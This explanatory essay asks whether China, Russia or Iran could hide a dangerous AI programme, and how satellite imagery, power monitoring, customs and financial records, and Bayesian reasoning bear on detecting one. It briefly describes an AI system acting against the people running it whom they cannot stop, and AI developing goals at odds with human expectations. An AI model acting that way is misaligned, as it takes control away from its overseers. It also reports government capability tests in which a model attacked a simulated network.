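# Whether China, Russia or Iran could develop dangerous AI in secret, and what open publications would reveal

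## What a secret, dangerous AI programme would be

A secret AI programme here means one whose existence, scale, capability or purpose a state conceals from outsiders. Governments, AI companies and security researchers disagree about whether a state could build dangerous AI without outsiders finding out. The debate is mostly about China, which has the chips, engineers and companies to train models close to the best in the world, and less about Russia and Iran, which have far less computing power. Some think a serious programme would show up in research papers, chip purchases, new buildings or better state surveillance. Others think no government would bother to hide one, and still others think a government could hide one if it tried.

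"Dangerous" is the harder word. It is best to define it by what a system could do, since the same model can draft tax returns and break into a bank. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, list biological attacks, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over highly intelligent systems. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company behind the Claude models, adds military advantage and the use of AI to speed up AI research. That makes five dangers:

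- **Cyberattack:** a model finds flaws in software and writes the code that exploits them.
- **Biological weapons:** a model coaches people through steps that used to require an expert.
- **Military advantage:** models choose targets, steer groups of drones or plan operations faster than an opponent can.
- **Automated AI research:** models do the work of AI researchers, so that each generation helps to build the next and a small lead may grow quickly.
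- **Loss of control:** a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it, which endangers its owner as much as anyone else.

Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, meaning models about as capable as the best in the world at the time. Some of the dangers require a frontier model, but others may not.

### Training, running and the H100e

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who has the finished parameters can then run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips for months. Running one copy for one person takes little compute, but running thousands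 of copies around the clock needs a large data centre of its own.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100e. The conversion is rough because memory and the links between chips also affect how well a cluster works.

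An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Dividing a model's total training compute by this figure gives the number of H100e needed to train it in that time. The totals below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, and the last column gives the resulting number of H100e.

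| Model (2025) | Country | Training compute, in operations | Epoch AI's confidence | H100e for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | about 1,300 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | about 4,800 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | about 21,000 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | about 160,000 |

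These figures are minimums for a whole programme, since a laboratory also uses compute for experiments and failed runs. They are also old, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. A leading model of late 2026 therefore probably took several times more compute than its 2025 predecessor.

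The five dangers require very different amounts of compute. Help with biological weapons probably needs the least, because a few people can question one capable model using a handful of chips or fewer. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) describes a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters that scored within a point of Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. Willison runs it on a laptop. The result shows how little hardware a fairly strong model can need once it has been trained, although a general index does not test biology.

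Cyberattack also begins low on the scale. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, the model attacked a simulated company network with no active defenders (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The model did much worse at the harder task of turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. So a state can attack weak targets by running an existing model, but attacking many well-defended targets at once requires a better model and far more chips.

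Military uses vary widely in how much compute they need, from a small model on board a drone to a large one that reads intelligence reports for an entire command. Automated AI research almost certainly needs the most, because a state would have to run many copies of a frontier model and also give them chips for experiments. Anthropic argues that the search for better training methods takes a lot of compute, so a shortage of chips slows that search as well. The compute needed for a loss of control is harder to estimate. If the risk comes from systems more capable than any today, it would take large training runs to create, unless somebody finds a way to train such systems with much less compute.

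Whether China could hide a dangerous AI programme depends on the kind of programme. A covert team using a published model to attack hospitals would fit in an office, but a covert attempt to automate AI research would need resources closer to those of an entire industry.

### Four things a state might hide

A state can hide that a programme exists, how large it is, how capable its models are, or what they are for. Some of these are much harder to hide than others, and people on different sides of the dispute often have different ones in mind.

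A project's **existence** is easy to overlook while the project is small. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and that hardly anyone had heard of it before its breakthrough in early 2025. It went unnoticed because few people were looking, not because it was hiding. A project with tens of thousands of chips has suppliers, builders and a power company who all know that something is there.

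The scale of an AI programme is easier to conceal than its existence. Google is publicly known to have trained Gemini 3 Pro, yet Epoch AI's data include no figure for its training compute. If an American company can withhold that figure for a product it sells to the public, a Chinese ministry can too. Outsiders may still estimate the size of a data centre from its chips or power supply, but they will find it harder to learn what share of the chips was used to train one model.

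**Capability** is even harder to observe from outside. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own, and released it only to selected partners. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, an observer counting the company's chips could not have told that it was so much better at hacking than the previous model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for their developers.

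**Purpose** is probably the easiest of the four to hide, because civilian and military users can share the same model and chips. Anthropic writes that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is buying commercial DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. DeepSeek is well known and anyone can test its technical skill, but nothing in the models would show this military use.

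### How far behind the Chinese models are

On general tests in late 2026, the best publicly available Chinese models are roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Kimi K3 then came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's (2026) index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 also beat Fable 5 in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding tests, but the headline was premature. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model at least four months behind and more likely six, and thought its benchmark scores flattered it. In October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported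 a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap was 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May, but a few per cent on an index can still amount to months of work. At the end of November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible lag of up to nine months. The gap also depends heavily on the task. In *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work by the data vendor Surge AI, the best American model passed 10.8 per cent of attempts and the best Chinese one 1.6 per cent.

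Cyberattacks are the danger most relevant to a covert programme. UK AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the frontier in cyberattack skills by four to seven months. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or adapt the model. The institute had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

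All of these comparisons use models that testers could access, so they would not reflect a stronger model that a Chinese laboratory was holding back. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies now seem to keep their best models proprietary, but outsiders can usually still buy access to a proprietary model and test it. American companies also hold models back, so the gap between the best unreleased systems could be wider or narrower than the gap between public ones.

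### Secrecy today and cheating on a future agreement

No treaty forbids a state from training a frontier model or requires it to report one. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but does not cover software. China could train a leading model at a closed military site without breaking any international rule on AI. The closest thing to a prohibition is US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to named countries or buyers. These controls give a Chinese laboratory a reason to hide where its chips came from, even if it is willing to publicise the model.

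Most research on detection is about a different situation, in which states have signed an agreement and one of them cheats. Baker and colleagues are a good example. They divide the inspector's job in two: checking that the compute use a state declares is what the state says it is, and checking that there is no undeclared use, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Their scope is thousands of chips running for several months, which leaves out the office-sized programmes described above. They propose six layers of checks:

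- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for instance, how much power the chips draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Most of these need the inspected state's consent, though spying does not, and the technical ones also need years of development. Most of the public evidence about China today consists of satellite images and open-source information, which the paper includes only as less robust supplements to the six layers.

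Conclusions about verifying a treaty therefore don't carry over to detecting a secret programme today. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident of catching violations, but they assume inspections and equipment that nobody has in China now. Treaty inspectors also have the very hard task of ruling out cheating by a state determined to conceal it. Even if they couldn't do that, a programme today might still be noticed, because a state with no rule to break may take few precautions.

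Silence is also weaker evidence without an agreement. Parties to an agreement could treat another party's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Today, a Chinese laboratory that publishes nothing might be hiding a weapon, protecting a trade secret, or busy with other work.

### Why the answer matters

Fear of a rival's AI already strongly influences policy. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter export controls, which it thinks could help to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists in Washington fought strict safety rules by arguing that they would hand America's advantage to China. They write that the Chinese government similarly backed away from stricter proposals, amid talk that failing to develop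 was the greatest threat to security.

None of these arguments requires a secret programme, since a rival working in the open is frightening enough, but secrecy makes them much harder to answer. If China's leading laboratories visibly slowed down, an American government might slow down too. But visible restraint will not reassure officials who believe the real effort is hidden, and they can keep arguing for racing ahead whatever the evidence shows.

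CNAS (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, described a debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Proposals ranged from a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI to military pre-emption so that nobody could. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers what a state might do if it found itself behind. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the options Stokes discusses include sabotage, cyberattack and the bombing of data centres. A government could therefore attack a nuclear power over a hidden programme that doesn't exist, or wrongly dismiss a real one and learn of it only when its rival uses it. Stokes has urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to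 justify such an attack.

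## The case that a serious programme would be noticed

People who doubt that a state could hide a serious AI programme usually point to its size. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider whether a state could build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, without provoking its rivals to attack. The state could try to keep the project secret, but they call this "likely impossible given the scale required". They expect rivals to monitor the energy, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers that such a project would need. They add that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in wartime secrecy, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

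Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a form of deterrence in which states threaten to disable any rival project that gets close to superintelligence, which they can do only if they find it first. Frontier development, the paper argues, needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. The paper makes this point about protection from bombs, but it also means the data centres would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, because spying is their job even when the stakes are low.

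Katzke and Futerman asked whether China would discover an American project. Their argument about physical evidence applies equally to a Chinese project, since Chinese data centres need power and cooling too, but their argument about human sources applies less well. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, and that the Chinese state has far fewer limits on watching its own people. American analysts should therefore expect fewer leaks from China than Chinese analysts get from the United States, and they have to rely more on evidence from chips, buildings and power use.

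### A trace at every stage

A state that wants a frontier model has to obtain chips, power them, hire people who can train models, and invent or copy the necessary methods. It then has to use the model to gain any military advantage or to find dissidents. Each stage can leave a signal. Chips can show up in customs and payment records, data centres in satellite images and on the power grid, and hiring in job advertisements. Researchers may publish papers, and it can also be a signal if they stop. Once the state uses the model, the victims of a cyberattack can study the attack, and citizens may notice that censorship has become harder to evade.

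The argument relies most on hardware because hardware is difficult to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a large training cluster needs heavy cooling and power equipment, in buildings that can cover several football fields, while data, algorithms and finished models are files, which are much easier to copy and conceal.

The main argument that a serious programme would be noticed is that its government would have to hide every stage of it, and a single mistake could reveal it. This applies only to large programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They think that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e. On the estimates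 in the previous section, 4,800 H100e could have trained Qwen3-Max, a leading Chinese model of 2025, in 90 days, so a "serious" programme has to mean one larger than that.

### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for catching a state that breaks an AI agreement, and a way to evade each. It sorts the methods by whose cooperation the inspecting side would need.

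| Method | What it could pick up | How a state might evade it | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling units and heat | Build underground, or pump heat into a large body of water | None |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders' reports of hidden work | Keep the organisation small and secretive | None |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of large chip clusters | Put the data centre inside a power plant | None |
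| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and parts | Make chips at home or use older ones | None |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for AI hardware | Pay through shell companies | None |
| Data centre inspections | Number of chips and records of their use | Hide hardware or falsify the records | The inspected state |
| Chip factory inspections | Number and type of chips made | Hide production capacity | The inspected state |
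| AI developer inspections | Unauthorised code and training | Move the work to an unregistered organisation | The inspected state |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Alter the chip or fake its location | Chip-making countries |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | Change the chip's built-in software | Chip-making countries |

Only the first five methods on the list can be used on China today, and they cover chips, money, buildings, power and people. The list omits reading research papers and watching for the effects of a model in use. Wasil and colleagues leave the second of these to future research on how states deploy AI. Including both, an analyst following China has roughly seven kinds of evidence, though the verification literature has studied these two much less than the other five.

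The precedents that Wasil and colleagues collect suggest that these methods can work on China. The Open Nuclear Network, a research group, used commercial satellite images to find new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its electricity consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. But these precedents include only cases where somebody found something, so they cannot show how often the methods miss a hidden project.

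Wasil and colleagues accept that every method has gaps and compare the combination to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also consider every tool imperfect and recommend using several together. The case that a secret programme would be noticed depends on how much combining methods helps, which can be calculated with simple probability.

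### How weak signals add up

Suppose outsiders watch *n* signals, have the same chance *p* of noticing each one, and are no likelier to miss one signal because they have missed another. They miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five signals has a 30 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance of missing all of them is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, and the chance of noticing at least one is about 83 per cent. These probabilities, and all those in the rest of this section, are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* for any of these signals against a state that was trying to hide.

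By this formula, the argument can hold even if each kind of evidence is poor. If outsiders have only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each of five signals, they have a 41 per cent chance of noticing at least one. To keep that total risk down to 10 per cent, a state would have to limit the chance for each signal to about 2 per cent.

Splitting a programme into many small sites makes each site harder to see but increases *n*. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studies clusters as small as 16 H100 chips, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger American business, and calculates how many businesses inspectors would have to visit for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster. In a simplified version, inspectors choose businesses at random and recognise any cluster at a business they visit, so *p* is the share of businesses they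 visit. They would have to visit about 14 per cent of the businesses if the network had 20 clusters, and about 3 per cent if it had 100. Baker and colleagues note that a very decentralised network would also probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk. However, nobody carries out such inspections in China, and finding one cluster might not lead anyone to the rest.

### What silence is worth

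The same reasoning gives a value to finding nothing. Suppose an analyst begins with a 10 per cent belief that a secret programme exists. If there is no programme, the analyst has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing suspicious and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. If there is one, the chance of seeing nothing is the 17 per cent calculated above. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of a programme after five independent misses:

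(0.10 × 0.168) / (0.10 × 0.168 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.02

If there are 1,000 possible worlds, and a programme exists in 100 of them, an analyst would see no sign of it in 17. The other 900 have no programme, and the analyst would see nothing in 810 of those. An analyst who sees nothing is therefore in one of 827 worlds, of which 17, or about 2 per cent, contain a programme.

All this assumes that the five signals are independent. A single secrecy regime might suppress them all together, so that outsiders either notice several signals or miss the programme entirely. Suppose the joint chance of detection is then only 30 per cent, the same as for one signal. The programme stays unseen in 70 of the 100 worlds where it exists, and the analyst's belief falls only from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, as it would with a single signal.

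| How the five signals behave | Belief after silence, starting from 10% | Belief after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30% each | 2% | 16% |
| Suppressed together, 30% in all | 8% | 44% |

The last column is for an analyst who was already suspicious. Finding no evidence should change that analyst's mind if the signals are independent, but should barely affect it if the signals fail together. Two people with the same lack of evidence can therefore disagree about China mainly because they disagree about how its secrecy works.

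China probably falls somewhere between the two rows, depending on who controls each signal. A single order from Beijing could stop a group from publishing, take down its job advertisements, keep its purchases out of public tenders and classify its electricity records, which would remove all four signals at once. The same order could not delete an exporter's records in another country or stop a large building from giving off heat, and it might not stop an employee from defecting. Most of the independence between signals comes from those the state does not control, so a programme is more likely to be noticed if it uses imported chips than if it uses chips made in China.

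### Someone has to be looking

The chance *p* of noticing any one signal is the product of the chances that the programme leaves a trace, that somebody collects it, and that this person recognises what it means. If those chances are 80, 60 and 60 per cent, *p* is 29 per cent, close to the figure used above. If nobody watches three of the five signals, the chance of noticing anything falls from 83 per cent to 51 per cent.

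Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them, which suggested that American intelligence had not warned them. DeepSeek was not hiding, so the last two factors, collecting and reading, may be weaker than the physical argument assumes. These failures can also affect every signal at once, because an agency that doesn't take a possibility seriously will overlook the chips, the building and the papers.

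People who do this work with public sources say it needs more support. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, used scientific publications to track Chinese work on general AI. It concluded that local tracking efforts like this one could not continue without a national programme behind them. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the job to anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators piece together scattered records, and predicts that it will need many people and a lot of money. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres covers sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Most of the other 85 per cent is not secret, because Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites. But a site's absence from this catalogue, the best-known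 public one, is very weak evidence that the site does not exist.

### False alarms

Watching more signals also produces more false alarms. In the 1,000 worlds above, with independent signals, analysts raise an alarm in 83 of the 100 worlds that have a programme and in 90 of the 900 that do not. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a programme from 10 per cent to 48 per cent. If analysts add five more signals of the same quality, they detect 97 of the 100 programmes, but false alarms rise to 171 and the probability of a programme after an alarm falls to 36 per cent.

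If analysts wait for two signals before raising the alarm, real alarms fall to 47 and false ones to about four. An alarm is then more than 90 per cent likely to be right, but analysts miss over half of the real programmes. This also assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often won't be. In AI Frontiers, Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Such a service would need chips, large buildings and a lot of power, so an analyst could wrongly treat one project as three independent signs of a dangerous programme.

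Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when analysts screen a whole country. Parshall suggests flagging buildings that draw electricity almost evenly day and night, as AI chips do but most businesses don't. In one sample of larger American buildings, six out of 796 had this pattern. If that rate held for all the roughly 492,000 commercial buildings of that size, the screen would flag about 3,700 buildings that someone would have to visit. A second dataset, which models the national building stock, implies fewer than ten.

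### Noticing something and proving what it is

An alarm shows that something needs explaining. Baker and colleagues, discussing a treaty setting, would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The claim would justify questions, but it wouldn't show what the company did with the chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise says that finding AI data centres does not identify the models inside them. It proposes that the owners monitor and report how customers use the machines, but a state with a secret programme would be very unlikely to order this. Some methods for sensing underground construction cannot tell a data centre from another kind of tunnel or bunker, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Harack and colleagues think that states can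 learn the broad shape of a rival's activities without its cooperation, such as its investment in compute and power, but cannot reliably learn what it computes.

Outsiders are therefore much more likely to detect a programme's existence and rough size than its capability or purpose. Arnold argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much as chips, compute and data centres. Overhead imagery would not show those improvements. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford doubts that deterrence by sabotage would hold, partly because AI development is less visible than nuclear weapons.

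American analysts might well suspect a large Chinese diversion of AI chips long before they could prove it. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a future deal in which the United States and China restrict AI. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could gather between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The middle estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, roughly nine times what a 90-day training run for Grok 4 would have needed.

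How much proof a government needs depends on what it plans to do. A 48 per cent chance that a programme exists is more than enough reason to order new satellite images or hire more analysts. It is far too low to justify bombing a data centre, because there is a 52 per cent chance that no programme exists.

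## The case that no state would choose a secret programme

Some people doubt that China has a secret AI programme because they cannot see why it would want one. Whether outsiders would notice such a programme is a separate question. China could easily hide a small laboratory that trains worse models than the ones anyone can download, but it would gain nothing from it. A centre with a million chips for automating AI research might be both very tempting and hard to hide.

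Motive matters to the sums in the previous section because it sets the belief an analyst starts with. Most of those sums began with a 10 per cent chance that a programme exists, which an alarm raised to 48 per cent. Suppose the case against secrecy is good enough to justify starting from 1 per cent. With the same five independent signals and the same rate of false alarms, the probability after an alarm is

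(0.01 × 0.832) / (0.01 × 0.832 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.08

An analyst who accepts the motive argument should therefore expect about twelve out of thirteen alarms to be false.

### What secrecy would cost

China's best models come from companies that sell them. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), an essay from a Chinese reading society, names three leaders: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. All three companies published their models' weights.

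The Chinese state has no comparable record as a developer. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, noted in early 2025 that the government had spent only $300 million on its "AI megaproject", which funded dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry later backed general AI projects that aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips. Even if all 1,024 were H100s, training DeepSeek-R1 on them would take nearly four months. A government that wanted to build a frontier model in secret would probably have to take over part of a successful company.

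Joining a secret state programme would put an AI company's business at risk. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that Chinese firms make five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI. A company absorbed into a ministry would lose those customers and the money they bring in for research. It would also lose outside help. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy document in which DeepSeek argues that open release speeds up academic research and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

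Secrecy would also make recruitment harder. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, points out that China has a limited number of star AI researchers, who form a tight circle, and that many of them have worked or studied abroad. Some of the scientists behind China's first nuclear weapons and satellite could not speak publicly about their work for decades. An AI researcher with offers from several famous companies would accept such terms only if they had a very good reason or were forced to.

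Open models also give China influence abroad. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng compares open release to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". According to Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, open release draws foreign developers and poorer countries into China's orbit while American companies keep their models closed. President Xi Jinping made openness a theme of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A commentary on the speech from the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), calls for open source and sharing, and quotes Xi as saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and no country's solo.

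At home, VandeHei reports, China aims to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, in ways that officials can monitor and steer. A model that only a ministry can use would not help factories, hospitals or exports. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that this kind of policy focus on adoption, together with constraints on the industry, has led Chinese developers to race along other axes of progress.

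These are good reasons for China not to hide a leading laboratory altogether, but much weaker reasons not to hide part of the laboratory's work. American companies keep their weights private and still have plenty of customers, because they sell access online. Jordan, one of the ChinaTalk writers, expects Chinese companies to do the same, since Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have to earn money from their models, whereas Nvidia can profit from cheap models by selling chips. A ministry could also compensate a company for keeping its best model off the market. And hiding a model's purpose takes almost no effort if the armed forces use the same version as everyone else.

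### Is China racing to general AI?

A state that does not believe in AGI would be unlikely to build it in secret. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an invented debate about this belief between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Sceptic.

Much of their disagreement is about a translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of 通用人工智能. The Believer reads the phrase as AGI. The Sceptic answers that it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles more than one kind of task, and that the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained it that way a couple of months later.

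The Sceptic also compares Chinese and American spending on AI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) in support for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, which the bank meant to spread over robotics, new materials and much else. The plan for Stargate, an American data centre project, was to spend $100 billion a year on AI computing alone. Regulation also caused delays in China. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public.

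ChinaTalk concludes that the Sceptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy, and finds no central push for AGI. This is weak evidence against a secret programme, because a government that had one would be unlikely to announce it. More importantly, several of the dangers in this dispute do not depend on AGI. An official who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still want a model that can break into foreign networks, and may want nobody else to have it.

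Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, makes the best case for the Believer, starting with the 2017 national AI plan, which made "general artificial intelligence" models and theory a research goal. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The city adopted measures in 2023 to explore "new paths" to general AI. Shanghai named five branches of the subject in April 2025, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, and that August the central government set AI milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

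Johnson probably reads too much into some of this. He counts a contest for practical applications in Anhui province as a step towards AGI, and he finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi that never used the term. But the Beijing institute is hard to explain as an interest in practical applications alone. Johnson's evidence does show that parts of the Chinese state want general AI, and that they are pursuing it in public, with named institutes and published plans.

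At the time of ChinaTalk's debate, DeepSeek's founder was already saying that the company's goal was AGI. By late 2026 Chinese developers were also talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has called it a critical path to AGI and warned that it brings new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan for it, titled "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

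Self-improving AI is the danger that needs the most compute, and some of China's best-known researchers are publishing roadmaps to it. Any order from Beijing to keep such work secret has not reached them. The forum writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they have less reason than some American companies to see their next model as a decisive weapon.

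### Official fears of an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article about an "intelligence explosion". It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Three days later Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

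The article may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down. The Chinese term for "explosion" can also mean something looser, like "burst". Still, the article makes one popular account of Chinese thinking look dated. In September, VandeHei had written that China worries little about rogue AI ending humanity and that the regime mainly fears AI turning against it. State media had carried warnings before. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February interview, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should come first, although the newspaper noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

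Such fears could lead a government either to race or to hold back. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that people worry about extinction from AI only if they think AI could become extremely powerful, and a government that thinks so has more to gain from getting there first. But a government that expects to lose control of a system has good reason not to rush it. Either way, it has less reason to let a company publish the system's weights. The article is therefore slight evidence for a secret race, and stronger evidence that Beijing will restrict its strongest models.

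China's security officials have more specific worries that are also reasons for restriction. In April the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi* about the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. According to Trivium China's (2026) summary, Chen listed intelligence work, target recognition and combat operations among the uses, and saw them having a "tremendous impact" on future warfare. A minister who thinks this will probably not want to give away China's best model.

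### A known company with a withheld model

China could keep most of the benefits of openness by letting a well-known company go on selling models and publishing papers while the state kept the most capable version secret. Outsiders would know that the programme existed and could roughly estimate its size, but they would be wrong about its capability.

*China's Mythos Moment* tells three fictional stories about how this might come about. In June, Tang said that China would match Anthropic's Mythos, a general model with unusually strong hacking skills, before the end of the year. The stories are about what Beijing would do with such a model, which the article calls GLM 6.

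**Open release.** Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Security experts then discover that it finds unknown flaws as well as Mythos does, but by then nobody can recall it. Beijing accepts the damage for the sake of sales and influence, but checks later models more strictly.

In a staged release, ministries and large state companies get the model first to repair their own systems, while the security ministry looks for flaws it can use abroad. Trusted companies get it next. Officials keep evaluating the model because none of them wants to answer for what happens after release, and the public eventually gets a weakened version.

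In the withheld-model scenario, new rules give the government first access to every major model. When GLM 6 proves exceptional, the government keeps the full version for its own use, including defence, and Z.ai publishes a weakened copy. The company gets a lucrative contract and some of its rivals' compute. From outside, Z.ai looks like a normal laboratory, but staff on government work have to surrender their passports. Other countries hear rumours and later notice more cyberattacks.

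Four ChinaTalk writers gave their odds:

| Writer | Open release | Staged release | Withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

These are guesses by four colleagues, and Zhang's accounts for much of the last column. Without it, the average for a withheld model is 15 per cent. But three of the four think a restricted release of some kind is more likely than an open one, and Aqib's odds also favour restriction when the staged and withheld cases are added together.

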